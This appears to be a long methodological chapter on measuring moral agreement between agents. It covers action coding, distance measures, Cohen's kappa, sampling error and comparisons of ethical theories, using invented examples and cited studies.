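Splitting an act into finer categories can lower an agreement rate but never raise it, because two choices that match on a detailed description also match on any rougher version of it. Everyone agrees if the only category is "did something", and nobody agrees if the description includes the exact banknotes people handed over and the words they used. A study that offers two options will therefore tend to find more agreement than one that offers ten, even if the participants are equally alike.

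In the money experiment, describing the action as "kept some of the money" would put everyone who made real choices in perfect agreement and hide large differences in how much they kept. The standard deviation was £4.80, so someone one standard deviation below the average kept about £7.70, and someone one standard deviation above it kept about £17.30. The first person would have spent more than four times as much as the second to protect the volunteer.

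When a label is based on several choices, how it is defined can also change the result, even though the choices stay the same. Dickinson called participants utilitarian if they chose the smaller loss in all 12 scenarios in which the two groups differed in size. When he used only the six scenarios in which both groups had something to lose, the 13-point effect of earlier answers fell to 7 points and was no longer significant on the usual test. He also used two definitions of an immoral act, and only the looser one included stepping in to redirect the loss when the two groups were the same size.

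Sometimes two descriptions divide the acts in different ways, and neither is finer than the other. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. One of them might direct the first shock to the single volunteer and let the pair take the second. If the options are "redirects the shock" and "doesn't", this person acted differently each time. If they are "shocks those who have already suffered" and "shocks those who haven't", the distinction didn't apply in the first round, and the person followed a clear rule in the second.

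It is reasonable to treat two acts as different if either person, or anyone affected, would see a moral difference between them. The friend who needs rent money would probably care whether she got money or advice, but not whether the money came in cash or by bank transfer. People will disagree about some of these differences, so it is safer to report the agreement rate for both a rough and a detailed description of the acts. The researcher should also choose the descriptions before seeing the answers, to avoid picking the ones that give the more striking result.

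### Whose child gets the ticket

When Ruth and Sam each give the spare ticket to their own child, the researcher can describe both acts as "favour their own child" and count a match. The researcher could also record that Ruth gives the ticket to Ruth's child and Sam gives it to Sam's child, and count two different acts. Identifying the children by name lowers the agreement rate from 90% to 70%.

A description is *agent-indexed* if it refers to whoever is acting, as "own child" does. Whether to use such descriptions depends on what it means to put Sam in Ruth's situation. If he takes on her family ties, her daughter becomes his and gets the ticket. If he remains Sam, with his own son, his son gets it. Defining a policy as an action for every situation doesn't settle this, so the researcher has to say whether the situation includes being the girl's parent.

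Agent-indexed descriptions suit someone who wants to know whether two people follow the same moral rules. People usually teach moral rules this way too, as in "look after your parents", which refers to different parents for different listeners. The prompts about reporting crimes also used such descriptions, calling the culprit the witness's own friend or relative. Descriptions that use names are better for predicting whether two people will get in each other's way, or whether one could safely leave a decision to the other. For example, if Ruth leaves the concert ticket with Sam while she is on holiday, her daughter won't get it.

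Agent-indexed descriptions can also make conflict between selfish people look like agreement. If two passengers would each take the last seat in a lifeboat, both "save themselves", so they match perfectly even though they would fight over the seat. Two people who would both give it to the youngest passenger match under either description. The difference between the agreement rates under the two descriptions therefore shows how much of the agreement consists of each person favouring their own side.

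### Comparing what people permit

Ruth and Sam both think that money and advice are acceptable ways to help a friend. If one gives money and the other gives advice, they may have no moral disagreement, but comparing single choices treats this like any other difference. If two people permit the same two acts and each picks one at random, they will match half the time. With four permitted acts, they will match a quarter of the time.

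The alternative is to compare *permitted sets*, the acts each person thinks are acceptable in a situation. Ruth and Sam have identical permitted sets for the four rent situations and the two tickets. Their sets differ for the four cash payments, where Ruth permits only declaring the money and Sam also permits keeping quiet. If only identical sets count as a match, they agree in 60% of the situations. The researcher can also give partial credit by dividing the number of acts both permit by the number at least one of them permits. This gives 1/2 for each cash payment and raises the overall rate to (6 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 80%.

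Comparing permitted sets can reveal a disagreement that comparing choices would miss. Ruth and Sam always declare their cash, and both would say that declaring it is right. They differ over whether anything else would be right too, and a yes-or-no question about declaring can't show this. Conversely, two people may follow moral theories that are deontically equivalent, meaning that the theories have the same permitted sets everywhere, and still choose different permitted acts.

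There is some evidence that people don't simply see one option as right and the other as wrong. In the ten dilemmas that students rated before the mouse experiment, they separately rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person and how appropriate it was to refuse. If they had seen one option as right and the other as wrong, a high rating for one would have gone with a low rating for the other. But the correlation between students' average ratings for the two was only −0.12, so some students must have found both options fairly acceptable, or both fairly bad.

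Permitted sets take longer to collect than single choices, because researchers have to ask about every option. They also record people's judgements, so they don't show when people break their own rules. When Sam refused to help his friend, he did something that neither he nor Ruth thinks is acceptable, and only a record of his behaviour shows this.

### Morality, law, habit and fear

Sam declares his cash income because he is afraid of an audit, so it seems odd to count this as evidence that he and Ruth have similar morals. Leaving out the four cash payments would give a rate of 5/6, or 83%, for the other six situations, but it would also remove the clearest moral difference between the two.

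Changing the situation works better. If the tax office abolished audits, for example, Ruth would still declare the money and Sam would not. Replacing the original situation with this one lowers their agreement rate from 90% to 50%. The same method works for habit and for fear of what others think. To find out whether someone tips waiters out of habit, we can ask what they do in a country with a different custom. To find out whether someone gives to charity to impress others, we can look at gifts that nobody else will hear about.

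Researchers can also ask people about their motives, but the answers are harder to verify. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked participants whether they had felt watched, and found no significant relationship between their answers and how much money they kept. Only 15 people answered, which is too few to rule out a relationship.

Participants in Bostyn's shock experiment with human volunteers gave different reasons for letting the pair take the shock. Some said they would not actively harm anyone. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate, or thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe whether a choice maximises well-being or conforms to a moral norm, not why the person made it. But the participants' reasons would lead to different choices in other situations. For example, someone who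 chose the pair because they had each other might choose differently if all three volunteers sat together.

Together, the researcher's coding decisions can move Ruth and Sam from complete agreement to almost none. Ruth and Sam agree in all ten situations if the researcher asks only whether the acts are right, but if the researcher records behaviour, separates money from advice, names the children and removes the audits, the two match only when both give a friend money for the rent.

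### A checklist for coding actions

1. State whether the data are judgements, predictions or observed behaviour, and use the same kind for everyone.
2. List the possible acts before looking at the answers. Include doing nothing, and decide how to treat missing answers. (DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the six language models, gave usable answers to only 82% of the prompts about its own decisions.)
3. Calculate the agreement rate for a rough and a detailed description of the acts.
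4. Say whether descriptions identify people by name or by their relation to the person acting. If the choice matters, report both rates.
5. For at least some of the situations, ask which other acts each person would have accepted.
6. Where a law, a custom or an audience might explain a choice, add a version of the situation without it.
7. Have two people code some of the answers independently, and report how often they agree.

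## Calculating how often two agents agree

Once a researcher has chosen the situations and decided what counts as the same action, calculating an agreement rate is simple arithmetic. However, different reasonable methods can rank the same people differently.

Ana, Ben and Cara are invented agents who each answer yes or no to ten requests. Ana and Cara both say that people should do whatever does the most good. Ben says that people must keep their promises first.

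| Request | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Small favours, such as giving directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Donate to a local food bank | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7. Donate to a local hospice | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8. Break a promise to a friend to pay for a stranger's operation | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9. Keep a trivial promise and miss a volunteer shift | No | Yes | No |
| 10. Lend a car to a drunk friend | No | No | No |

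Cara turns down the two charities because she thinks her money would do more good abroad. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Ana's choices are 1111111100, Ben's are 1111111010 and Cara's are 1111100100.

### The basic formula

The action distance between two agents A and B is

d(A, B) = Σ w(s) × [A(s) ≠ B(s)]

Here A(s) is what A does in situation s, w(s) is the weight of that situation, and the weights add up to 1. The square bracket equals 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. The sum runs over all the situations, and the agreement rate is 1 − d(A, B).

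When each of the ten situations has a weight of 0.1, the distance between Ana and Ben is 0.2 because they differ in situations 8 and 9. The distance between Ana and Cara is also 0.2 because they differ in situations 6 and 7. Ana therefore agrees 80% of the time both with the person who shares her principle and with the person who rejects it. Ben and Cara differ in four situations, so they agree 60% of the time.

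A single number doesn't show which questions two people answer differently. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, 45 differ from Ana's answers on exactly two questions, including Ben's and Cara's.

Unequal weights can separate the two pairs. Suppose situation 8 counts ten times as much as each of the others, perhaps because a life depends on it. The weights then total 19. Ana and Ben differ on situations with a combined weight of 11, a distance of 58%, while Ana and Cara differ on situations with a combined weight of 2, a distance of 11%.

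Dropping easy situations lowers both rates equally in this example. Without the five small favours, Ana agrees with each of the others in three of the remaining five situations, or 60%. All three also agree in situation 10, where they refuse to lend the car. Without that situation, both rates fall to 50%.

The formula treats every mismatch as equally large, which is too crude for some choices. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had language models observe hidden game-playing programs and write programs that would play the same way. They scored each copy by its average action distance from the original, replacing the bracket in the formula with a distance between 0 and 1 for each pair of actions. In poker, for example, a copy that bets 90 chips when the original bets 100 is much closer than one that folds.

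The same method works for donations. If Ana gives the food bank £100, Ben £90 and Cara nothing, dividing each difference by £100 puts Ana at 0.1 from Ben and 1 from Cara. The graded distance has to obey the triangle inequality, because otherwise the weighted sum may not. Squaring the scaled differences would violate it, because gifts of £0 and £100 would be 1 apart, but each would be only 0.25 from a gift of £50.

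Graded distances also make it harder to say what counts as close. As a baseline, Rahmani and colleagues drew five strategies at random from their pool. Their average distance from the target was 0.10 in the game RoboCode and 0.57 in the game Halite. A copy at distance 0.2 would therefore be worse than a random draw in RoboCode but much better than one in Halite. Distances from two moral studies that define actions differently may not be comparable either.

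### Two agents at distance zero

The action distance is symmetric, and with fixed weights it obeys the triangle inequality. Ben and Cara are 0.4 apart, the sum of their distances from Ana and therefore the most the inequality allows.

This distance is a *pseudometric* rather than a full metric, because two different agents can be at distance zero. Singer and Regan are at distance zero over any set of situations in which they always choose alike, as are Ana, Ben and Cara over situations 1 to 5 and 10.

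Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, formally define a distance between agents for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The distance is a weighted sum, over a finite set of states, of the distance between the two agents' actions. They point out that even the distance on a single state is a pseudometric, though not a metric, since agents who act alike in that state may act differently in others. But their list of axioms wrongly says that a pseudometric is zero *if and only if* the two agents are identical, which is the condition for a metric and contradicts their own example. The condition should say only that identical agents have distance zero.

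They also argue that some differences shouldn't count. In their definition, two agents are identical if the first has zero probability of reaching a point where the second would act differently. Two vegetarians who disagree about eating a lamb killed by a car would then be the same agent, as long as the first never comes across one. This makes sense for someone studying how a program performs in a particular game, but it works less well for moral views, because the situations people meet depend partly on luck.

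Raisbeck and colleagues also weight situations by how often a particular agent meets them. They call one version "a sort of backseat-driver metric", because it compares what B would have done at each point on a path that A took. Suppose Ben never meets situation 8, because he is careful about what he promises, and meets the other nine equally often. The distance between him and Ana is 0.2 over her ten situations, but 1/9, or about 0.11, over his nine. A researcher can use either agent's situations, as long as every comparison uses the same set.

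RevengeBench uses this kind of weighting, comparing each copy with the original in situations the original got into. A copy could make terrible choices in positions the original always avoids without affecting its score. A sample of one person's daily life has the same limitation.

### When agents choose at random

A policy may give only the probability of each action. Suppose that Ana breaks the promise in situation 8 with probability 0.8, and Ben does so with probability 0.4. One way to compare them is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

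TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two agents choose action a. With only two options, this is the difference between their probabilities of saying yes, which is 0.4.

The other way is to let each of them choose once, independently, and ask how likely the choices are to differ:

M(p, q) = 1 − Σ p(a) × q(a)

Ana and Ben's independent choices differ with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.56. If Cara also breaks the promise with probability 0.8, her total variation distance from Ana is zero, but their independent choices still differ 32% of the time. By this measure, Ana is also at distance 0.32 from herself, just as Hare was at distance 0.42 from himself when he sometimes ordered meat.

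Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, used a measure built from independent draws to compare states of a game. The measure is a *diffuse metric*, their term for one that allows a nonzero distance from a thing to itself. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but it is misleading as a measure of moral difference because indecision alone makes people look far apart.

Total variation removes the part of the mismatch that comes from drawing each agent's action independently. Suppose Ana and Ben both use the same random number between 0 and 100. Ana breaks the promise if it is below 80, and Ben if it is below 40. They differ only when the number falls between 40 and 80, which happens 40% of the time. No other way of linking their choices makes them differ less often. *Wasserstein distance* is the general name for a distance based on the best possible pairing. *State-Action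 Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that it can never exceed the distance based on independent draws.

Castro and colleagues also describe a correction that subtracts half of the distance between each agent and itself. Ana's distance from herself is 0.32 and Ben's from himself is 0.48, so the corrected distance between them is 0.56 − 0.16 − 0.24 = 0.16. For a yes-or-no choice, the corrected distance always equals the squared difference between the two probabilities, here 0.4². It is zero for identical agents, but like any squared difference it can break the triangle inequality. Its square root is again the total variation distance.

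Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain why it is useful to look at the probabilities that models give to each option. One language model might give two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another might give them 0.51 and 0.49. If a researcher records only each model's most probable option, the two models appear to disagree completely, even though their probabilities are almost the same. A model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 would be recorded as agreeing with one that gives 0.51 and 0.49, although the first is nearly certain and the second is almost evenly split.

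Goel and colleagues measure observed agreement by multiplying the probabilities, as in the formula for M. This gives nearly the same result for their two example pairs of models, 50% agreement for the first and 51% for the second. The total variation distance is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.48 for the second, which fits the verbal description much better.

Total variation has the drawback of requiring the probabilities. If each person chooses only once in each situation, we can see only whether their choices match. Repeating the question helps estimate the probabilities, but with few repetitions, chance differences look like real ones. If Ana and Cara both had a probability of 0.8 and each answered ten times, their observed frequencies would differ by about 0.14 on average.

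Both agents also need the same list of options. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the distance between two agents by adding up the differences between their action probabilities under the same observations. According to the paper, this becomes unfeasible when the agents have different sets of possible actions. A rich person who can pay for a stranger's operation and a poor person who can only offer sympathy have different options, so a mismatch between their actions may reflect their wealth rather than their morals.

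Small differences at each choice can also add up to a large difference between two lives. Raisbeck and colleagues show that if two agents' action probabilities differ by less than δ at each step, their probable histories after t steps differ by less than t × δ. Suppose two people on the same path have a 1% chance of diverging at each choice. After 50 choices, the chance that they have diverged is about 39%, which is within the limit of 50 × 1%, or 50%.

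### Correcting for chance

Ana says yes to eight of the ten requests, and so does Ben. If they had scattered their yeses at random, they would still have matched 68% of the time: both would say yes in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and no in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The most common correction for this is *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected from two people who choose independently but say yes as often as these two do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it. Dan, another invented person, says yes to everything.

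| Pair | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.545 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.091 |
| Ana and Dan | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Dan's answers show why it can help to correct for chance agreement. He agrees with Ana as often as Ben and Cara do, but only because Ana usually says yes, and Dan would say yes even to lending his car to a drunk friend. Kappa makes this correction, so it is the better measure of whether two people respond to the same features of a situation.

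It is less obvious that Ana should score as closer to Cara than to Ben. The difference comes entirely from how often each person says yes. Ana says yes eight times and Cara six, so they can match in at most eight of the ten situations, which they do. Ana and Ben say yes equally often, so they could have matched in all ten. Kappa therefore scores Ana and Cara higher because they disagree only as much as Cara's fewer yes answers require. That may be right if Cara just has a stricter standard for the same thing. But refusing to give to local charities is a moral choice, and someone comparing moral views would normally want to count it.

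Kappa also depends on the wording of the questions. Suppose the researcher reworded situations 6 and 7 to ask "Do you keep your money?" instead of "Do you donate?" Ana and Ben would answer no and Cara yes. Everyone's behaviour and all the agreement rates stay the same, but Ana and Ben each say yes six times instead of eight, and Cara eight times instead of six. Kappa rises to 0.583 for Ana and Ben and stays at 0.545 for Ana and Cara, so by this measure Ben is now closer to Ana than Cara is.

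This problem arises because "yes" means donating in one question and lending a car in another. Goel and colleagues faced the same problem with multiple-choice exams, where option A in one question has nothing to do with option A in the next, so they based the expected agreement on how often each model gave the correct answer rather than how often it chose each option. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of the questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Correcting for this let the researchers see whether the models tended to make the same mistakes.

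Their method needs an answer key, and there is no agreed answer to whether Ana should break her promise. A researcher could use the majority's verdict as the key, but the correction would discount the agreement that comes from sharing the majority's morals. That is reasonable for testing whether two dissenters dissent in the same way, but it makes no sense for measuring how much morality people share.

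Kappa hides consensus most clearly when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave the same rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those shared ratings were "yes". If the examiners had agreed on 27 yeses and 26 noes instead, kappa would have been 0.77 with the same agreement rate.

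Moral judgements of blatant wrongs are similarly lopsided. Suppose two people each judge 100 such acts, and each finds five acceptable, with no overlap between the two sets of five. They both condemn the other 90. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. It would be absurd to report that these two people have less in common morally than strangers who answer at random, since the calculation assumes that those strangers also condemn 95% of the acts. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case in which kappa is negative although the raters usually agree. If both people condemned all 100 acts, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

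A simpler correction assumes that chance would split the answers evenly between the options. With two options, the result is 2 × p_o − 1, or 0.6 for Ana and Ben and also for Ana and Cara. This figure doesn't depend on the wording, but when every study has two options, it gives no information beyond the agreement rate. It is more useful when studies have different numbers of options. Agreement of 80% gives 0.6 with two options and 0.75 with five, because matching by luck is less likely with more options.

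Researchers can also compare the result with a named baseline instead of with chance, though they still have to choose the baseline. Rahmani and colleagues measure the distance between a simple starting program and the target, then report how much of that distance each copy has closed. The best language model closed 72% of it and the weakest 34%. If Dan is the baseline, Ben and Cara have closed none of his distance from Ana, because all three are at 0.2.

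For moral comparisons, it is best to report the plain agreement rate first, along with how often each person chose each action. Kappa can then show whether they agree more often than a shared habit of saying yes would explain. It should not replace the agreement rate, because two people who both refuse to rob their neighbours do agree about that, even if their agreement is predictable.

### Sampling error

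If the ten situations are the only ones that matter, Ana and Ben agree in exactly 80% of them and there is nothing to estimate. Usually, though, a researcher wants to generalise from a sample to a larger set. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to sampling, is approximately

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of independent situations. At 80% agreement over 100 situations, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs about 8 points in each direction, from 72% to 88%. Halving the error takes four times as many situations, so getting it down to 1 point would take 1,600.

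Ten situations are far too few for this purpose. Eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 49% to 94%. Someone who tossed a coin for each request would have a 5.5% chance of matching Ana at least eight times.

The formula assumes that each situation provides separate evidence, but real situations often come in groups. Five questions about eating different animals may all depend on one belief about animals. If 100 situations consisted of 20 such groups, and each pair of people either agreed on every situation in a group or disagreed on every one, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the standard error would be 9 points instead of 4.

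Unequal weights have a similar effect. The equivalent number of equally weighted situations is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. When situation 8 counts ten times, this gives 19² / (9 + 10²), or about 3.3. The difference between Ben and Cara, with distances of 58% and 11%, is less decisive than it looks, because it comes from the equivalent of about three situations and depends mostly on one promise.

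Comparing two agreement rates requires some care, because both may come from the same situations. Suppose that over 100 situations Ana agrees with Cara 84 times and with Ben 76 times. If only Cara matches Ana in 16 situations and only Ben does in 8, the difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 4.8 points. Even 100 situations, then, would not clearly show that Cara is closer to Ana than Ben is.

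### The noise limit

A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't make people more consistent. Suppose the table shows Ana's usual answers. She always gives them in situations 1 to 5 and 10, but only 80% of the time in situations 6 to 9. If she answered all the questions twice, without remembering her first answers, her two answers would match 68% of the time in each of those four situations (0.8² + 0.2²) and about 87% of the time across all ten.

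A person with exactly the same dispositions as Ana would also agree with her 87% of the time. So if Ana and another person agree at that rate in a study, the result is no evidence that they differ. How consistent people actually are has to be measured, so anyone who reports an agreement rate should ask at least some participants the same questions twice.

Someone who *always* gave Ana's usual answers would agree with her 92% of the time, because only Ana's answers would vary. That is higher than the 87% rate at which Ana would agree with herself. The 87% limit applies only to people whose probabilities are the same as hers.

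The correction by Castro and colleagues provides a way to allow for noise. For agents who choose independently, it amounts to averaging the two people's rates of agreement with themselves and subtracting their rate of agreement with each other:

corrected distance = (r_A + r_B) / 2 − agreement rate

Here r_A and r_B are how often A and B repeat their own answers. With two options, the result is the average squared difference between their probabilities, so it is zero if they have the same dispositions. A researcher can calculate it by asking each person every question twice, without estimating a probability for every situation.

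Suppose Ben wavers as much as Ana does, in the same four situations. They would still agree 80% of the time on average, because they would match less often in situations 6 and 7 but more often in situations 8 and 9. If both always gave their usual answers, the corrected distance would be 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If both waver, it is 0.872 − 0.80 = 0.072. An agreement rate of 80% can therefore reflect either a firm disagreement about two of the ten requests or a much weaker difference between two people who waver.

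On a retest, people who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, and people whose circumstances have changed may look less consistent. The three rates in the formula also have sampling error. With 100 situations, each rate is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, so a corrected distance of 7 points is hard to tell from zero.

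## Comparing the result with distance in stated principles

Ana agreed with both Ben and Cara on eight of the ten requests, although she shares a principle only with Cara. A comparison of principles would put her closer to Cara than to Ben. To work out how much closer, a researcher could count the rules two people both endorse, compare how they rank those rules, or compare the structure of the theories behind them.

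### Shared rules, ranked rules and structure

The simplest way to compare two people's stated principles is to count the ones they share. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) describes a format for writing down moral theories in which the core of a theory is its collection of principles. One such principle is that lying to anyone who deserves moral consideration is immoral. A researcher can divide the number of shared principles by the number that at least one of the two people accepts, which is the same calculation as for permitted acts.

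Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all accept four everyday rules: don't endanger people, save lives, help others, and keep promises. Measured by the rules they share, every pair is at distance zero, even though they disagree about which rule should give way when two rules conflict.

The overlap also depends on how finely the researcher divides the rules. Two people who share three of five rules have an overlap of 60%. If the researcher splits one shared rule, "don't harm people", into separate rules against killing, injuring and threatening, the overlap rises to five of seven, or 71%, although neither person's views have changed.

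Ranking the rules accounts for conflicts between them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a model by the philosopher John Horty in which each rule links a premise to a conclusion, such as "if you promised to do something, do it", and an ordering gives some rules priority over others. One can compare two people's orderings by counting the pairs of rules they rank differently. Ana and Cara both rank not endangering people first, then saving lives, helping others and keeping promises. Ben ranks keeping promises first, followed by the other three in the same order. He and Ana therefore disagree about three of the six possible pairs.

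| What one compares | Distance from Ana to Ben | Distance from Ana to Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rules | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the rules | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choices in the ten requests | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ranking explains why Ben kept both promises. It can't explain why Cara gave nothing to the food bank or the hospice, because she ranks the rules as Ana does and differs only in believing that her money would do more good abroad. Principles lead to actions only when combined with beliefs about the world, and all three ways of comparing principles omit those beliefs.

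A fixed ranking can also be too rigid. Ana breaks a trivial promise so that she can work a volunteer shift, but she would presumably not break a promise to drive a friend to hospital just to give a tourist directions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes Horty's second kind of model, in which the priority of the rules depends on the context. Two people might then rank the rules identically in a hospital and differently at a party. To get a single distance, the researcher would have to average over situations and decide how much each one counts, as with action distance.

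Two people can agree on the rules and their order but disagree about where the rules come from. A rule utilitarian selects rules by their consequences, while a deontologist may regard the same rules as basic. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) criticises a test of language models for overlooking this. The test's deontology questions check whether a model can obey certain rules, which a follower of almost any moral theory could do. The paper argues that moral theories differ in their structure, and that several of them are compatible with an emphasis on rules.

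### Which properties matter and how they weigh

Comparing the structures of moral theories requires a common format. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) provides one by specifying, for each theory, which properties of the options matter in each situation and how those properties weigh against each other.

Let K be a situation and O(K) the options available in it. A theory permits some of those options, R(K), which may be all of them, one of them or, in a moral dilemma, none. Let N(x, K) be the set of morally relevant properties that option x has in K. Dietrich and List then use a weighing relation, written ⊵, that compares sets of properties. The permitted options are

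R(K) = {x in O(K) : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in O(K)}

In words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh, or at least tie with, those of every available option.

Three of their illustrations show how this works. Suppose an official must distribute welfare among three people, each entitled to 5 units (the numbers are invented).

| Option | Welfare of each person | Total | Entitlements met |
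|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 4, 4 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 5 | 17 | 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 2 |

For a utilitarian, the only relevant property is total welfare, and more outweighs less, so only A is permissible. On an entitlement theory, the relevant property is whose entitlements an option meets, and meeting more outweighs meeting fewer, so only B is permissible. A "satisficing" utilitarian permits any option whose total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. The threshold here is 16, and A and B both meet it, so both are permissible.

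Without option A, the utilitarian and the entitlement theorist both choose B. So does the satisficer, because C's total of 12 is less than 0.8 × 17 = 13.6. Three officials who faced only choices like this one would agree for different reasons 100% of the time.

Dietrich and List use their format to classify theories in six ways. They call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the option itself, such as total welfare, ever matter. Satisficing utilitarianism is not consequentialist in this sense, because whether an option meets the 0.8 threshold depends on the alternatives. The other five distinctions concern whether the same properties matter in every situation, whether it matters who is acting, whether one property matters or several, whether the weighing relation is consistent enough to read as "at least as good as", and whether a property counts the same way whatever other properties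 are present.

Structural distance, defined as the number of these six distinctions on which two theories differ, would be a poor measure of moral similarity, and Dietrich and List don't propose it. A theory that requires people to maximise total welfare has the same structure on all six counts as one that requires them to minimise it, yet a follower of one would be horrified by a follower of the other.

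The same theory can also have more than one structure. Ethical egoism requires each person to pursue their own interests, and Dietrich and List show that it can be written in two ways. In the first, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Bob's matters when Bob chooses. This version is consequentialist, but what matters varies with the situation. In the second, a single property, "the agent's own welfare", matters in every situation. This version is not consequentialist, because whether an option has that property depends on who is choosing. The two versions of egoism would therefore differ on at least two of the six distinctions.

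It would be better to compare the theories' relevant properties and their weights directly. Dietrich and List apply their format to a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will kill ten people unless a passer-by, Jim, kills one of them. On one theory, only the number of deaths matters, so Jim should kill. Another theory adds a second property, whether the chooser does the killing, and forbids any option with that property. The number of deaths matters in both theories, and they give the same verdicts whenever no option involves the chooser killing anyone. They would therefore be fairly close together whether measured by their properties or by how often they agree in everyday life, even though they conflict over Jim.

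A researcher using such a measure on real people would have to find out which properties matter to them. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), it is widely accepted that reasons for and against an act, together with basic categories such as "permitted", are enough to capture the common structure of most ethical theories. Reasons also vary in strength. An interviewer could therefore ask people which features of a case counted for or against an act and how strongly, though this works only if they know their own reasons.

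### Rewriting a promise as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that consequentialists and their opponents disagree less deeply than they seem to. *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter in a 2025 book by Marius Baumann, traces the idea to a method that James Dreier published in 1993. Dreier takes whatever features of an act a non-consequentialist theory treats as important and counts them among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. The resulting claim, which Douglas Portmore later called the Deontic Equivalence Thesis, is that for any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory, there is a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdict on every act.

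The chapter shows why the recipe needs a second step. In a version with names and numbers added, Ben has made one promise and his friend Rosa has made two. If Ben breaks his, Rosa can keep both of hers, and otherwise she will have to break both. In a separate case the roles are reversed, and Ben can keep his promise only if Rosa breaks her two. The rule is that people must keep their own promises whatever happens to other people's. The aim is to find penalties for broken promises that give the same verdicts as this rule when everyone picks the outcome with the higher score.

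| Penalty for a broken promise | Ben keeps / breaks | Rosa keeps / breaks | Who follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for anyone's promise | −20 / −10 | −10 / −20 | Rosa only |
| 30 for Ben's, 10 for each of Rosa's | −20 / −30 | −30 / −20 | Ben only |
| 30 for one's own, 10 for anyone else's | −20 / −30 | −10 / −60 | Both |

No single scale works for both people, because it would have to value Ben's promise both more and less than Rosa's two. The solution is to give each person a separate ranking of outcomes, in which their own broken promises count for more. Philosophers call such a ranking *agent-relative*. Ben's ranking can favor keeping his promise even if he gains nothing from it.

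Even these penalties don't reproduce an absolute rule. If Ben could stop Rosa from breaking four promises by breaking one of his own, keeping his promise would score −40 and breaking it −30, so his ranking would favour breaking it. To prevent this, his own broken promise would need an infinite penalty. Ben might also be able to avoid breaking two promises next year by breaking one today. His ranking favours breaking one, but deontological theories typically forbid it, so the ranking has to depend on the time of the choice as well as the person. Baumann thinks it remains to be seen whether philosophers can overcome every such technical difficulty.

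Dietrich and List argue that the recipe has limits, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. If the guest is offered a big, medium and small piece, they may take either the medium or the small one, so a ranking would have to place those two level. When only the medium and small pieces are offered, the guest must take the small one, so the ranking would have to place it higher. No ranking can do both. The conflict disappears if "the medium piece when a bigger one is available" counts as a different option from "the medium piece when it is the biggest". But if every option can occur in only one situation, a ranking merely repeats the verdicts.

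Portmore and Dreier also don't claim that a single consequentialist theory matches all its rivals. Each rival may need its own consequentialist copy. The copy of Ben's rule, for example, is at action distance zero from Ben but 0.2 from Ana, because she gives her own promises no special weight. So if someone calls themselves a consequentialist, we can predict little about what they will do unless we also know how they rank outcomes.

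One can also go the other way and turn a consequentialist theory into a list of duties by writing a separate command for every act the theory requires or forbids. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar procedure as producing a shopping list. Baumann suggests a more presentable version, with general duties to keep promises and help others that can outweigh each other. The weights are chosen to match the consequentialist's verdicts.

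Critics call this gimmicky. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of the same book, reports Paul Hurley's objection that the ranking of outcomes in such a theory can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". Baumann replies that someone might have arrived at the same ranking independently, by adjusting their views about acts and outcomes until they fitted together. This reply defends the copied theory as a possible moral view, but when a philosopher has built a ranking to match Ben's verdicts, the match is no evidence that consequentialists and promise-keepers were close to begin with.

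### Parfit's convergence and Baumann's underdetermination

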